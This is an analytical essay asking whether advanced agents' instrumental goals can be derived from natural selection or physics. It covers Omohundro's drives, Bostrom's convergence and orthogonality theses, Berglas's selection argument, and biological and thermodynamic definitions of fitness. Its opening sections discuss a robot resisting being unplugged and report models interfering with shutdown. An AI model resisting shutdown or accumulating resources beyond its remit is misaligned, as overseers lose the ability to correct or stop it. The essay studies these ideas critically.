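# Can the instrumental goals of advanced agents be derived from fitness or physics?

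## The question and the four steps of the derivation

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different aims will share some intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and gathering resources, because these help with almost any other aim. Philosophers and AI researchers use it to predict how advanced artificial agents would behave, even without knowing their aims in detail. The usual argument starts from an agent that has an aim and can plan. A less familiar argument starts from physics and natural selection: only some kinds of system last, so the agents still around in the long run will be of those kinds, whatever their makers intended, and we could say something about their goals in advance. How much of this second argument holds is in dispute, and different sciences can test its parts.

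### Two explanations of one refusal

*AGI-08 Talk* (Steve Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk on AI, describes a robot that tries to stop its owner from unplugging it. Why would a robot built only to play chess do that?

Omohundro argues that a game-playing robot would work out for itself that it needs to stay on, without anyone programming it to want to survive. If it ranks possible futures by how many games it wins, it ranks those in which it is turned off near the bottom, because it can't win any more games once it is off. It therefore picks actions that keep it running.

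The other answer is that we only observe the robots that survived. Suppose engineers built many robots with different habits, and people unplugged the ones that allowed it. Eventually every robot still running would be one that resisted, even if none of them had reasoned about anything. Berglas makes the general argument in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* that whatever is bad at existing does not exist for long. He concludes that existence is the single "super goal" of every agent, and that goals such as playing chess or making paperclips are only ways of reaching it. He notes that the chess computer Deep Blue played as well as it could, and that its makers would have turned it off if it had played badly.

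Both explanations could be true of the same robot. Reasoning requires foresight and predicts that even the first robot built would resist being unplugged, whereas selection requires a population and time, so it predicts nothing about the first robot. The explanations also differ on a robot whose goal is to use as little electricity as possible. On Omohundro's account, it would let its owner unplug it, because it has no obvious reason to resist. On the selection account, such robots would become rare. The result of selection also depends on who removes the robots. If owners scrap every robot that resists, the survivors will be docile. Berglas accepts this for now, because while people control the software, programs survive by pleasing them, much as pigs survive by being fat.

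Other writers make the same distinction. *The convergent dynamic we missed* contrasts internal optimisation, in which a system works towards explicit goals, with external selection of components for needs that nobody specified. *Instrumental convergence without agency* examines whether resistance to shutdown is a rational choice or a structural necessity, and tries to derive some of the same features from the organisation of persisting systems, without using decision theory.

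Tests on current systems do not settle which explanation is right. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reports earlier findings that some tool-using frontier models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. The paper's own test is far simpler, a forced choice between KEEP and STOP in made-up shutdown scenarios, and it cautions that a preference for KEEP does not demonstrate a self-preservation motive. Interfering with shutdown to finish a task fits Omohundro's account well enough, but a habit left over from training could produce the same behavior.

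### Final and instrumental goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent pursues because doing so helps it achieve something else it wants. Here, an agent "wants" an outcome if it chooses actions by how well they bring that outcome about, whether or not it feels anything.

Economists represent final goals with a utility function U, which gives every outcome a number. A rational agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

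EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

Suppose the chess robot would win 1,000 more games if it kept running and none if unplugged. Resisting works half the time, and the effort reduces the 1,000 wins to 950 when it does. The expected value is therefore 0 games for complying and about 475 for resisting. Survival is an instrumental goal here only in the sense that it makes wins more likely, since U doesn't include survival itself.

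*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gave the first well-known list of such goals. It called them drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. According to Omohundro, sufficiently advanced systems will model and improve themselves, state their goals clearly as utility functions, approximate rational economic behaviour, protect those functions from modification and their measuring systems from corruption, protect themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) later grouped the drives into self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement.

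In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed five convergent goals and a more guarded thesis. He argued that some instrumental goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People do not have a drive to file tax returns, though filing them serves most of their goals. For each of the five goals, he gave a reason to pursue it and cases where that reason does not apply.

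| Bostrom's goal | Nearest item in Omohundro | Why it serves most final goals | Where the reason gives out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Self-protection | An agent that is still around can keep working for its goal | Software with exact duplicates may not need any particular copy |
| Goal-content integrity | Protecting the utility function | A future self with the same goal will go on serving it | Changing a goal may make a promise credible or save storage |
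| Cognitive enhancement | Self-improvement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | Good advice may be at hand, or knowledge may cost too much |
| Technological perfection | Efficient use of resources | The same inputs yield more of what the agent values | Developing and learning the technology may cost more than it returns |
| Resource acquisition | Resource acquisition | Matter, energy, space and time can serve almost any project | Collection may be expensive, or rivals may hold everything already |

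Bostrom uses the sea squirt as an example of cognitive enhancement ceasing to be useful. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Resource acquisition is harder to prevent than it seems. Even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips might go on gathering resources to keep checking that it has made 32, as long as no other action would serve its goal better.

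Both lists are contested. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that no leading defence establishes convergence in a form strong enough to support the fear that AI systems will seize power. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes goal preservation in particular, arguing that an agent that gives up a goal does not thereby fail in its pursuit of means to that goal.

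Omohundro's talk had already discussed selection briefly, as a slower and cruder route to rationality than self-improvement. He said that evolution and markets both push towards rationality because competitors exploit the irrational habits of animals and firms. But evolution and markets select only against weaknesses that some competitor is exploiting now, whereas a self-improving AI could look for every possible weakness in advance.

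### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom argued that intelligence does not bring particular final goals with it, even if almost every agent shares these instrumental goals. According to his orthogonality thesis, how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants, so even a brilliant agent might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that a very intelligent agent that wants only paperclips is possible. The strong form is that such an agent is no harder to build or run than the goal itself requires. Suppose aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and they would remember to eat in the meantime.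 An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same thinking without the payment, and on the strong form it would need no blind spot or distortion in its reasoning to keep wanting them.

Arbital contrasts orthogonality with "inevitablist" claims, such as the claim that any AI will end up pursuing only its own survival as a final end. Berglas holds nearly that position, but the two sides are partly addressing different questions. Orthogonality concerns which agents someone could design, while Berglas is concerned with which agents will be left after a long competition. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay of April 2026, makes this distinction explicit. It grants that a brilliant paperclip-maker is logically possible but denies that one would survive realistic training, self-modification and competition. It argues that survival, resources and capability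 become "attractors rather than mere instruments".

The essay does dispute the strong form at one point. An agent that revises its whole picture of physics has to keep translating "paperclip" into the new picture, and the essay treats this as an ongoing burden that rivals with simpler aims avoid. Arbital concedes that it would count against orthogonality if agents had special difficulty keeping an arbitrary goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns of the opposite error, which is to go from the modest claim that strange minds are possible to the much bolder claim that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated in the minds people will actually build.

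### Selection in any material

Natural selection requires more than "only what lasts is left". In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for it. Members of a population must differ (variation), copies or offspring must resemble what they came from (heredity), and the inherited differences must affect how long a variant lasts or how many copies it leaves (differences in fitness). Fitness here means a variant's expected success in lasting and leaving copies in a given environment, though biologists dispute the exact measure.

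The unplugged chess robots met only part of this. They varied, and some outlasted others, but they left no copies. Selection without copying can only pick out the longest-lasting robot among those already present. Heredity lets small advantages compound. If a variant makes up 1 per cent of a population and leaves 10 per cent more copies than its rivals in each generation, it reaches half the population in about 48 generations and 99 per cent in about 96. New variation can then arise among its descendants, and selection can build on the advantage they inherited.

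Universal Darwinism is the claim that the three conditions lead to natural selection in any material, since none of them refers to genes or cells. Richard Dawkins used the phrase in 1983 for his conjecture that life anywhere in the universe would evolve by natural selection, and in 1995 the philosopher Daniel Dennett described selection as a procedure that does not depend on what it runs on. Others have since applied the idea to firms, scientific theories, computer programs and, more speculatively, whole universes. Berglas applies it to software that competes for money and hardware, and also to single components, such as a theorem prover that drops out of use when a better one appears.

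*The Selfish Machine* discusses an argument by Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, who held in 2019 that AI systems have no reason to develop drives for dominance because, unlike people, they do not come from natural selection. One reply is that instrumental convergence needs no evolutionary history. Another is that AI systems may come under selection after all. In his own paper, Bostrom treated an agent's origin as relevant to its motives. He expected an evolved alien to care about food, injury and offspring, since evolution tends to produce such motives, but said that an artificial mind need not care about any of them.

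Even so, universal Darwinism does not predict which variants will win. A thick shell helps in some environments and is a burden in others. To derive what agents will want from the fact that they undergo selection, we need a criterion of success that applies in every environment.

### The derivation

Physics looks like the natural place to find it, since every agent needs energy and no computer escapes the limits on computation. Written out in full, the argument from physical constraints to the goals of advanced agents has four steps:

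1. Physical and computational constraints fix a universal measure of fitness: one quantity that ranks all variants by their success under selection, in any environment and for any kind of organism or machine.
2. Advanced artificial agents undergo selection by that measure.
3. Selection produces behaviour that raises the measure.
4. That behaviour reveals goals, and so we can predict the goals.

Tim Tyler's *God's Utility Function* gives a bold version of step 1. Dawkins had asked what an engineer who designed living things would have been trying to maximise, and answered that it was the survival of DNA. Tyler's answer is entropy production, the rate at which a process turns usable energy into waste heat, divided by temperature. He prefers it because it covers flames and crystals as well as organisms, and he calls it a "genuine universal utility function".

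Berglas illustrates the remaining steps with a thought experiment in which several superintelligent machines make paperclips and an error leaves one of them without that goal. That machine no longer uses resources on paperclips, so over time it gets better at existing than the others and displaces them. From this he infers what such machines will ultimately want. However, an apple tree makes apples, people look after it for the fruit, and its genes persist, yet we need not suppose that the tree wants anything. Step 4 therefore needs a further argument to show when behaviour that serves persistence counts as a goal of the agent.

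If the derivation worked, it would add a way to predict what advanced agents will do. Bostrom names three: knowing what competent designers meant to build, knowing the human mind the agent was copied from, and knowing which instrumental goals serve nearly any final goal. The derivation needs none of these. Berglas's version, at least, is also more ambitious than the third, because it is supposed to yield final goals too.

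The claim that instrumental goals can be derived from fitness or physics has a weak and a strong version, and arguments for the weak one do not establish the strong one. The weak version says that constraints rule out some agents in the long run. A machine that uses more energy than it takes in will stop, and a lineage that loses copies faster than it makes them will end. Many possible agents remain, and the constraints do not rank them. The strong version says that a single quantity predicts what agents want. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* takes a position between the two, claiming that goals that work through intelligence have a systematic advantage, but only among agents that already persist, improve themselves and compete in rich environments.

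The steps need different kinds of evidence. Step 1 depends on what biologists mean by fitness, and on whether energy use or entropy production could substitute for it everywhere. The needs of self-maintaining systems and the limits on information and computation are also relevant to step 1, though they might support only the weak version. Step 2 depends on whether AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, as the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues they do, and on whether the selection that acts on them follows the universal measure or only what customers and developers like. Step 3 depends on whether selection maximises anything, and on what evolution has produced in organisms and in software. Step 4 depends on whether an agent selected for a result wants that result. Long-run competition tests steps 2 to 4 together, because Berglas expects it to make paperclip-makers lose their final goal.

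Formal results on power-seeking, from optimisation theory, derive some of the same instrumental goals without selection. They do not test any of the four steps, but they provide a comparison for the derivation. Where they hold, the derivation is not needed to explain the goals of survival and resource-gathering, and its remaining contribution would be a prediction about final goals.

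## What fitness means in biology and whether selection maximises it

Biologists have built a large mathematical theory around fitness, so their work is a good test of step 1, the claim that one measure of fitness holds everywhere. But they use several definitions of fitness, and each one fails in some cases.

### Offspring counted and offspring expected

The simplest definition of fitness is the number of offspring an organism leaves. In 1968 the biologist C. H. Waddington described the fittest individuals as those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation" (gametes are eggs and sperm). Herbert Spencer's 1864 phrase "survival of the fittest" seems empty on this definition. If "fittest" means "leaving the most offspring", the claim that the fittest leave the most offspring is a tautology, true by definition, and no observation could count against it. *Emergentism in the biological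 framework* explains that the reasoning is circular, because the answer to why the fittest organisms reproduce successfully is that successful reproducers reproduce successfully.

If fitness is defined as the number of offspring an organism leaves, differences due to luck also count as differences in fitness. If lightning kills one of two identical twins before it can breed, the other leaves more offspring, even though it was no better suited to its surroundings.

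Most philosophers of biology reply with the propensity interpretation, which Robert Brandon, Susan Mills and John Beatty worked out in the late 1970s. It treats fitness as a disposition, like fragility. A glass can be fragile without breaking, and if it does break, its fragility helps to explain why. In the same way, an organism can have a strong tendency to leave offspring and still leave none. The claim that fitter organisms usually leave more offspring then links a tendency to a result, and chance can make the result differ from the tendency. When such chance differences change the makeup of a population, biologists call the change drift.

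Cooper, in *Fitness and Explanation*, reports that one critic of this reply, the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg, denied that propensities could support explanations by natural selection. Propensities are also hard to estimate in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* gives the example of two types that left offspring in a ratio of 7 to 3 in the past but 5 to 5 in the latest generation. Either drift changed the ratio, or 7 to 3 was the wrong estimate of their propensities. Earlier counts can't settle which, because drift may have affected those too. Biologists have to study the organisms themselves to find out, for example, whether one type hides better from predators.

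Berglas's principle that whatever is bad at existing does not exist for long has the same form as Spencer's phrase. We cannot predict anything from it until we specify which features make a thing bad at existing, and once we do, the prediction could be wrong.

### Why the average misleads

Defining the propensity as the expected number of offspring, meaning the average over all possible outcomes, gives the wrong answer in quite ordinary conditions, though it is a natural way to make the propensity precise.

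Suppose good and bad years are equally likely. Individuals of type A leave 3 offspring in a good year and 0.5 on average in a bad one, individuals of type B always leave 1.4, and all parents die after breeding. B typically grows faster over many years, although A looks fitter by expected number of offspring, which is (3 + 0.5)/2 = 1.75 for A. B grows faster because growth multiplies from year to year. One good year and one bad year together multiply A by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and B by 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96. A's typical growth factor per year is therefore the geometric mean, √1.5, or about 1.22, compared with 1.4 for B.

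After 20 years, ten of each kind, a founder of type A has about 58 descendants and a founder of type B about 837. But A's expected number of descendants is about 72,600, because a few extremely lucky runs of weather pull the average up. The chance that A is ahead of B is about 25 per cent after 20 years and about 7 per cent after 100, and keeps shrinking.

The result depends on bad years hitting every A at once. If each individual's luck were independent of the others', a large population of A would grow by a factor of close to 1.75 every year and would beat B. Each individual faces the same odds in both cases, so we can't tell which type will win from a single organism's chances alone.

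The expected number of offspring needs other corrections too. A bird that hatches more chicks than it can feed may raise none of them. When average reproduction is low, greater variation in offspring numbers can even be an advantage. Brandon proposed subtracting a correction, f(E, σ²), from the expected number, where E is the environment and σ² is the variance in offspring numbers. He admitted that nobody can write the function down before studying the particular case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the list of corrections is probably endless, because competitors develop counter-strategies to any strategy for reproducing more.

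Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey offered a general formula in 2013. They consider every possible future history ω of an individual's descendants and take the average growth rate over an unlimited time:

F = exp( lim (1/t) × Σ P(ω) × ln N(ω, t) ), as t goes to infinity

Here P(ω) is the probability of the history, and N(ω, t) is the number of descendants at time t. The formula correctly gives 1.22 for type A and 1.4 for type B. It also ranks an organism that always leaves one offspring above one that leaves none or two with equal probability. Both average one offspring, but the second organism's line will almost certainly die out.

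The limit does not always exist, and Pence and Ramsey have to assume, among other things, that populations do not fluctuate chaotically. Crowding causes more trouble for a universal ranking because it stops lineages from growing without limit. The formula gives every such lineage that does not die out a growth factor of exactly 1, so they all tie.

### Invaders, relatives and lineages

Theorists who study crowded populations therefore ask how fast a type grows while it is still rare. *When Does Evolution Optimize?* (Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, 1996) treats this growth rate as the one master concept of fitness and writes it as ρ(X, E), the average exponential growth rate of type X in environment E. The environment includes everything that affects an individual's survival and reproduction, including the number and kinds of its rivals. Once a type has filled its habitat, its growth rate there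 is zero, and a mutant can invade if its own growth rate in that same habitat is above zero. In simple models, such as the one in *Evolutionary learning of microbial populations in partially predictable environments* (2025), the growth rate is a birth rate minus a death rate.

This definition requires a resident population so large that a few newcomers don't change conditions. Metz and colleagues concede that it can fail where individuals interact with only a few permanent neighbours. A positive growth rate also doesn't guarantee that a lone mutant survives its first few generations, or determine what happens once its descendants are common. The definition is universal in the sense that it applies to anything that multiplies. But it is a method for calculating fitness in a given environment, and step 1 needs a ranking that holds in every environment.

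Where neighbours are few and often related, biologists can sometimes use inclusive fitness instead. William Hamilton introduced it in 1964 to explain why some animals help relatives even when this reduces their own reproduction. A sterile worker ant has no descendants, so her fitness is zero by any measure that counts only descendants. Inclusive fitness adds her effect on her relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness *r*, and leaves out the effects of help she receives from others. Helping spreads if *r* × *b* > *c*, where *b* is the number of offspring the relative gains and *c* the number the helper loses. In most animals *r* is one-half for full siblings, so helping spreads if the helper gives up one offspring and her sister raises three more, since 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is greater than 1. The calculation works if we can say how much each helper contributed. If two helpers together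 add five offspring but either alone would add none, it isn't obvious how many to credit to each.

Frédéric Bouchard, a philosopher of biology, objects to using reproduction as the common measure of fitness, because some evolving things, such as clonal plants or the joint colonies that termites form with fungi, do not have offspring in any clear sense. He proposes that one lineage is fitter than another if it has a higher propensity to persist for a given time. A lineage can then persist by having more offspring or by controlling more energy, which Leigh Van Valen had proposed as the measure of fitness. W. Ford Doolittle has defended the related idea that selection can work through survival alone.

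This definition is closest to what Berglas means by being good at existing. Its weakness is that it depends on "a given length of time", and physics doesn't determine which length to use. Suppose one lineage has a 99 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years but no chance of surviving an ice age due in 20,000 years, while another has a 60 per cent chance of surviving both the first 1,000 years and the ice age. The first is fitter over 1,000 years, but the second is fitter over 20,000. Something that persists without copying itself also lacks the compounding that heredity allows.

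### Fit in endlessly many ways

*The Supervenience of Biological Concepts* (Rosenberg, 1978) gives a reason to doubt that these definitions are all rough measures of a single physical property that nobody has yet identified. Fitness supervenes on physical facts together with facts about behaviour and surroundings, which means that two organisms can't differ in fitness without differing in some of those facts. But two equally fit organisms may have nothing physical in common that explains why they are equally fit.

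Sober (1997), in *Two Outbreaks of Lawlessness in Recent Philosophy of Biology*, says that a fit zebra, a fit dandelion and a fit bacterium presumably have little in common physically. Selection adds to this variety. Prey animals that escape predators leave more young whether they escape by speed, armour, poison or camouflage, so all of these evolve. Rosenberg also used the supervenience of fitness on physical properties to explain why even biologists mistake the theory of natural selection for a tautology, although it makes real claims about the world. The mistake is understandable if no single physical property defines fitness, because the obvious thing left to measure is reproduction.

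Philosophers disagree about how much follows from this. Rosenberg later concluded that living things are too varied for biology to have any laws except the theory of natural selection. Sober replies that biologists have found many general truths about fitness despite its variety, so variety alone can't be an obstacle. Weber (1996), in *Fitness Made Physical*, argues that an organism's fitness causally depends on its physical properties and that biologists can use these properties to explain fitness differences, sometimes over a considerable range of cases. *New Ways to Look at Fitness* grants that the fitness concept of population genetics may figure in fairly general theories. It holds that supervenient concepts of fitness cannot, and that they should instead help us see the value of natural history.

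For step 1, Rosenberg's argument shifts the burden of proof but doesn't settle the question. Physical facts could determine how fit each organism is even if no single physical quantity matched fitness in every case. But a single quantity can sometimes describe systems that differ widely in their physical details. Gases at the same temperature can have their molecules arranged in countless ways, yet the average energy of molecular motion still tracks temperature. Anyone who thinks fitness has a similar physical counterpart has to name it and show that it predicts which variants outcompete others.

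### Fisher's theorem and what it leaves out

The derivation might work with a weaker premise, that selection always raises fitness in whatever sense applies locally. Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, from 1930, seems to prove this. As Sober states it, the rate at which a population's fitness increases at a given time equals the additive genetic variance in fitness at that time, which is roughly the part of the variation that parents pass on gene by gene. A variance can't be negative, so fitness apparently can't fall.

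Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, proves a simple version for types that breed true and have fixed fitness:

change in mean fitness = variance in fitness / mean fitness

Suppose half the individuals in a population leave one offspring each and half leave two. The mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the mean should rise by 0.25/1.5, or about 0.17. In the next generation, a third of the population leaves one offspring each and two-thirds leave two, so the mean rises to 1.67, as predicted.

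Sober calls the theorem a mathematical truth about populations of a certain sort. On the usual modern reading, it covers only the change in mean fitness that selection causes directly, with the environment and the effects of each gene held fixed. It does not imply that mean fitness rises overall, or that the best possible type will evolve. Fisher expected worsening conditions, including stiffer competition, to cancel much of the gain.

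Mutation alone can stop mean fitness from rising. Harris uses the Price equation, which splits the change in any trait's average into one term for selection and another for differences between parents and offspring. Because most mutations are harmful, the second term usually lowers mean fitness. Suppose type S leaves 3 offspring, half of them mutants that cannot breed, and type F leaves 2, a tenth of them such mutants. In a population that starts as all S, mean fitness halves in one generation, from 3 to 1.5. If both types are present, F takes over, because it multiplies by 1.8 per generation and S only by 1.5. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", because a type on a low, flat part of the fitness landscape, where mutations change fitness little, can outcompete one on a high, narrow peak, where mutations lower it sharply. Harris reports that experiments with viruses have confirmed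 the effect.

His main concern is AI systems that design their own successors, because the changes they make need not be small or random. In his model, mean fitness can fall towards zero if each program designs a worse one. He shows that fitness approaches the highest value the population can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of making a "locked" copy of itself. Long-run success in the model depends on a program's lineage exponent, which averages the fitness of its descendants arithmetically within each generation and geometrically across generations. This way of averaging also explains why types A and B differed.

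### When there is something to maximise

Even without mutation, fitness may have no maximum. For example, three types may compete like rock, paper and scissors. The table gives each type's growth factor per generation when it is rare in a population of another type.

| Rare type | Among rock | Among paper | Among scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Paper | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Scissors | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

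In rock-paper-scissors, paper invades rock, scissors invade paper and rock invades scissors, so none of the three strategies is the fittest. Such cycles occur in nature. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported in 1996 that male side-blotched lizards in California have three throat colours, each with a mating tactic that beats one of the others and loses to the third.

The same example shows how Fisher's theorem can be true while mean fitness stays constant. Let the population be 50 per cent rock, 30 per cent paper and 20 per cent scissors, with individuals meeting at random. The fitnesses are then 0.99, 1.03 and 0.98, the mean is exactly 1 and the variance is 0.0004. Selection would raise the mean by 0.0004 if those fitnesses stayed fixed. But as paper spreads, individuals meet it more often, the fitnesses change, and the mean in the next generation is exactly 1 again.

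Metz and colleagues worked out precisely when selection does maximise something. There must be a score ψ for each type and a score φ for each environment such that

sign of ρ(X, E) = sign of [ψ(X) + φ(E)]

In words, whether a type grows or shrinks depends only on the sum of one number for the type and one number for how favourable the environment is. They proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the score to predict the outcome for every set of available types. So X can invade a settled population of Y only if ψ(X) is higher than ψ(Y). A rock-paper-scissors cycle can't meet the condition, because paper would need a higher score than rock, rock than scissors, and scissors than paper.

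One of their examples does meet it. Birds compete for a fixed number of nest sites, and each spring the sites go by lottery to birds that survived the winter. Birds that gather more energy raise more young. If a mutant type raises three young while residents raise two, its numbers grow by a factor of (1 + 3)/(1 + 2), or 4/3, each year, and raising more young would be an advantage at any level of crowding. Selection therefore maximises the ability to gather energy. It also makes the environment as bad as it can be, because raising more young leaves more birds competing for each site. Metz and colleagues prove that these two effects always go together. If selection maximises some score of the types, it minimises some measure of the environment's quality as those types experience it.

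Even when such a score exists, the details of the environment matter. Metz and colleagues took a simple life history, in which animals that take longer to mature breed faster as adults, and asked what happens to the time to maturity if adults die sooner. They varied only how crowding does harm. If crowding reduces the birth rate, the time to maturity stays the same. If crowding kills juveniles, the time to maturity gets longer. If crowding delays maturity by a fixed amount, the time observed in the wild gets shorter. All three versions obey the same physics, but they differ in the quantity to be maximised or in how that quantity relates to what a naturalist would see.

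Metz and colleagues suspect that optimisation is so common in published models because theorists, knowingly or not, build their scenarios to allow it. In the journal version, *When does evolution optimize?* (2008), Metz, Mylius and Diekmann conclude that a pure optimisation approach works only when the feedback between a population and its environment is "of a particularly simple kind". Rohr and Loeuille (2022) similarly write that several studies have found that evolution rarely optimises at the scale of either populations or whole ecosystems.

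Small changes to a model can remove the optimum. In *Analysis of a functional response with prey-density dependent handling time* (2021), evolution minimises prey density if predators convert each prey animal into offspring at a constant rate and the populations reach equilibrium. If that rate varies with the time spent handling prey, the principle may hold only for some ranges of traits. Selection can also move a population away from the strategy that is best for the group. *ESS for life-history traits of cooperating consumers facing cheating mutants* (2010) works out the best joint strategy for a population that shares a resource, then shows that a rare mutant can invade by departing from it.

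### The case for treating organisms as maximisers

Many biologists still talk as if organisms try to maximise their fitness, and Alan Grafen has spent much of his career justifying this way of talking. His "formal Darwinism" project connects equations for how gene frequencies change with the economist's mathematical description of an agent choosing the best available option. If every individual in a population already does the best it can, selection produces no expected change and no available variant could spread. Grafen also proved the converse, that if both of these conditions hold, every individual is acting as a maximising agent would.

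*The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) describes the aim as showing that the link with optimisation is a basic fact about a wide class of selection processes rather than an accident of special cases. Its framework includes inclusive fitness, and its equilibrium cases correspond to evolutionarily stable strategies, which no rare mutant can beat. Grafen's result is compatible with that of Metz and colleagues, because it mostly describes populations that selection is no longer changing. It doesn't guarantee that a population reaches that state, and the rock-paper-scissors players never do unless they start in balance. The best option for an individual may also depend on what the others are doing, and then everyone can be maximising without any fixed score going up.

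Successful predictions are perhaps better evidence for the maximising view than the theorems are. Hamilton calculated what share of a parasitic wasp's offspring should be sons if *n* unrelated mothers lay eggs in the same place and their offspring mate there before the daughters leave. In the simplest version the answer is (*n* − 1)/2*n*, which is a quarter for two mothers and close to half for many. A lone mother should produce only enough sons to fertilise her daughters. Broods of the wasp *Nasonia* follow this pattern fairly well. But the formula gives the share that no rival can beat, and two mothers sharing a site would have more grandchildren between them if both produced fewer sons than a quarter.

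Honeybees do seem to maximise something. They often fly home with their crops only partly full. Paul Schmid-Hempel, Alejandro Kacelnik and Alasdair Houston found in 1985 that this makes sense if bees maximise the energy they gain per unit of energy spent, since flying with a heavier load takes more energy. A model in which bees maximise energy gained per unit of time fitted less well, though that quantity works for many other foraging animals. In each case biologists had to find the right quantity by studying the animal and how it lives, which a universal measure of fitness was supposed to make unnecessary.

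## Energy and entropy as universal measures of fitness

Although different foraging animals seem to maximise different measures of energy, several scientists since the 1920s have proposed that a single measure of energy or entropy determines which variants last, whether they are organisms, flames or machines. If one of these proposals is right, it provides the universal measure of fitness that step 1 of the derivation needs.

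### Maximum power

Living things need usable energy, and they degrade it by using it. Physicists describe this as a rise in entropy, which measures how evenly energy has spread out and therefore how little work it can still do. In 1886 the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann wrote that animals struggle for low entropy, which becomes available as energy passes from the hot sun to the cold earth. He thought energy itself was not scarce, because every object contains plenty of it as heat.

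In 1922, Alfred Lotka, a mathematician and chemist, argued that selection favors organisms that capture and use available energy faster than their rivals (Hall and McWhirter, 2023, *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics*). An organism can use energy for whatever it needs, including reproduction. Bostrom gives much the same reason for expecting agents with different goals to gather resources. Lotka concluded that selection would "increase the total energy flux through the system" (quoted in *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative*). But his system was living matter as a whole, and we cannot predict which of two species will displace the other from a tendency for all life together to process more energy.

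In 1955, the ecologist Howard Odum and his colleague Richard Pinkerton came closer to a ranking of competitors. Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026), in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*, report Odum and Pinkerton's view that maximum power output is the criterion of survival for many kinds of living and non-living systems "under the appropriate conditions". Power means useful work per unit of time. A system can fall short of maximum power by taking in too little energy or by wasting most of what it takes in.

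The ranking also depends on whether we count power per organism or per kilogram. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson prefers energy rate density, the power a system uses per unit of mass. By the usual rule of thumb for metabolism, a mouse uses about twenty times as much power per kilogram as an elephant, but the elephant uses several thousand times as much in total. The two measures therefore rank the animals in opposite order, and neither predicts which lineage will last longer.

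### Fast engines and efficient engines

Babajanyan, Koonin and Allahverdyan (2022), in *Thermodynamic selection*, worked out when selection would favour power and when it would favour efficiency. They treat each competitor as a heat engine, a device that takes heat from a hot source, turns part of it into work and passes the rest to something cooler. The engine's efficiency η is the share it turns into work. No engine can exceed the Carnot limit, η_C, which depends only on the two temperatures, and an engine at the limit runs so slowly that it delivers no power. In their model

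power = c × η × (η_C − η)

heat taken in per unit of time = c × (η_C − η)

where *c* is a constant. Power is zero at zero efficiency and again at the Carnot limit, and it peaks halfway between. An efficient engine also draws heat slowly, so it leaves more for its rivals.

Let the Carnot limit be 0.6 and *c* be 1. An engine then produces the most power at an efficiency of 0.3, taking in 0.3 units of heat per unit of time. Suppose two engines share a steady flow of only 0.4 units, as plants in a patch of forest share sunlight. They can't both run at an efficiency of 0.3, because together they would need 0.6 units. If they divide the flow equally, each takes in 0.2 units and runs at an efficiency of 0.4. If an established engine keeps running at 0.3, a newcomer gets the remaining 0.1 units and has to run at 0.5. Competition for a fixed flow therefore raises efficiency above the level that gives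 the most power. Babajanyan and colleagues compare the newcomer to invasive plants such as Chinese privet, which have more leaf area than native plants and use light more efficiently.

Competition for a finite stock has the opposite effect. Suppose two engines draw on 1,000 units of heat until none is left, with temperatures held fixed for simplicity. Each engine's share of the heat depends on how fast it draws. An engine of efficiency 0.4 draws twice as fast as one of efficiency 0.5. It therefore gets 667 units and turns them into 267 units of work, while its rival gets 333 and turns them into 167. The table gives the work each engine obtains against each rival.

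| Engine's efficiency | Rival at 0.3 | Rival at 0.4 | Rival at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 150 | 180 | 225 |
| 0.4 | 160 | 200 | 267 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 167 | 250 |

Two engines running at 0.5 efficiency would get 250 each, while two running at 0.4 get only 200 each. But whatever its rival does, an engine gets more at 0.4 than at 0.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each engine does better by running faster and less efficiently, but both end up worse off when both do so. A lone engine would gain nothing by running faster and could run close to the Carnot limit.

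Which engine is fitter also depends on how the contest turns work into descendants, even when the engines and the physics stay the same. An engine with efficiency 0.3 extracts 180 units of work from a shared stock while a rival with efficiency 0.4 extracts 160, so the 0.3 engine wins if the two are fighting over a single site. In a large population where many pairs each have their own stock, the 0.4 engine does better, because a rare 0.3 engine would get 180 while most of the others, paired with each other, would get 200.

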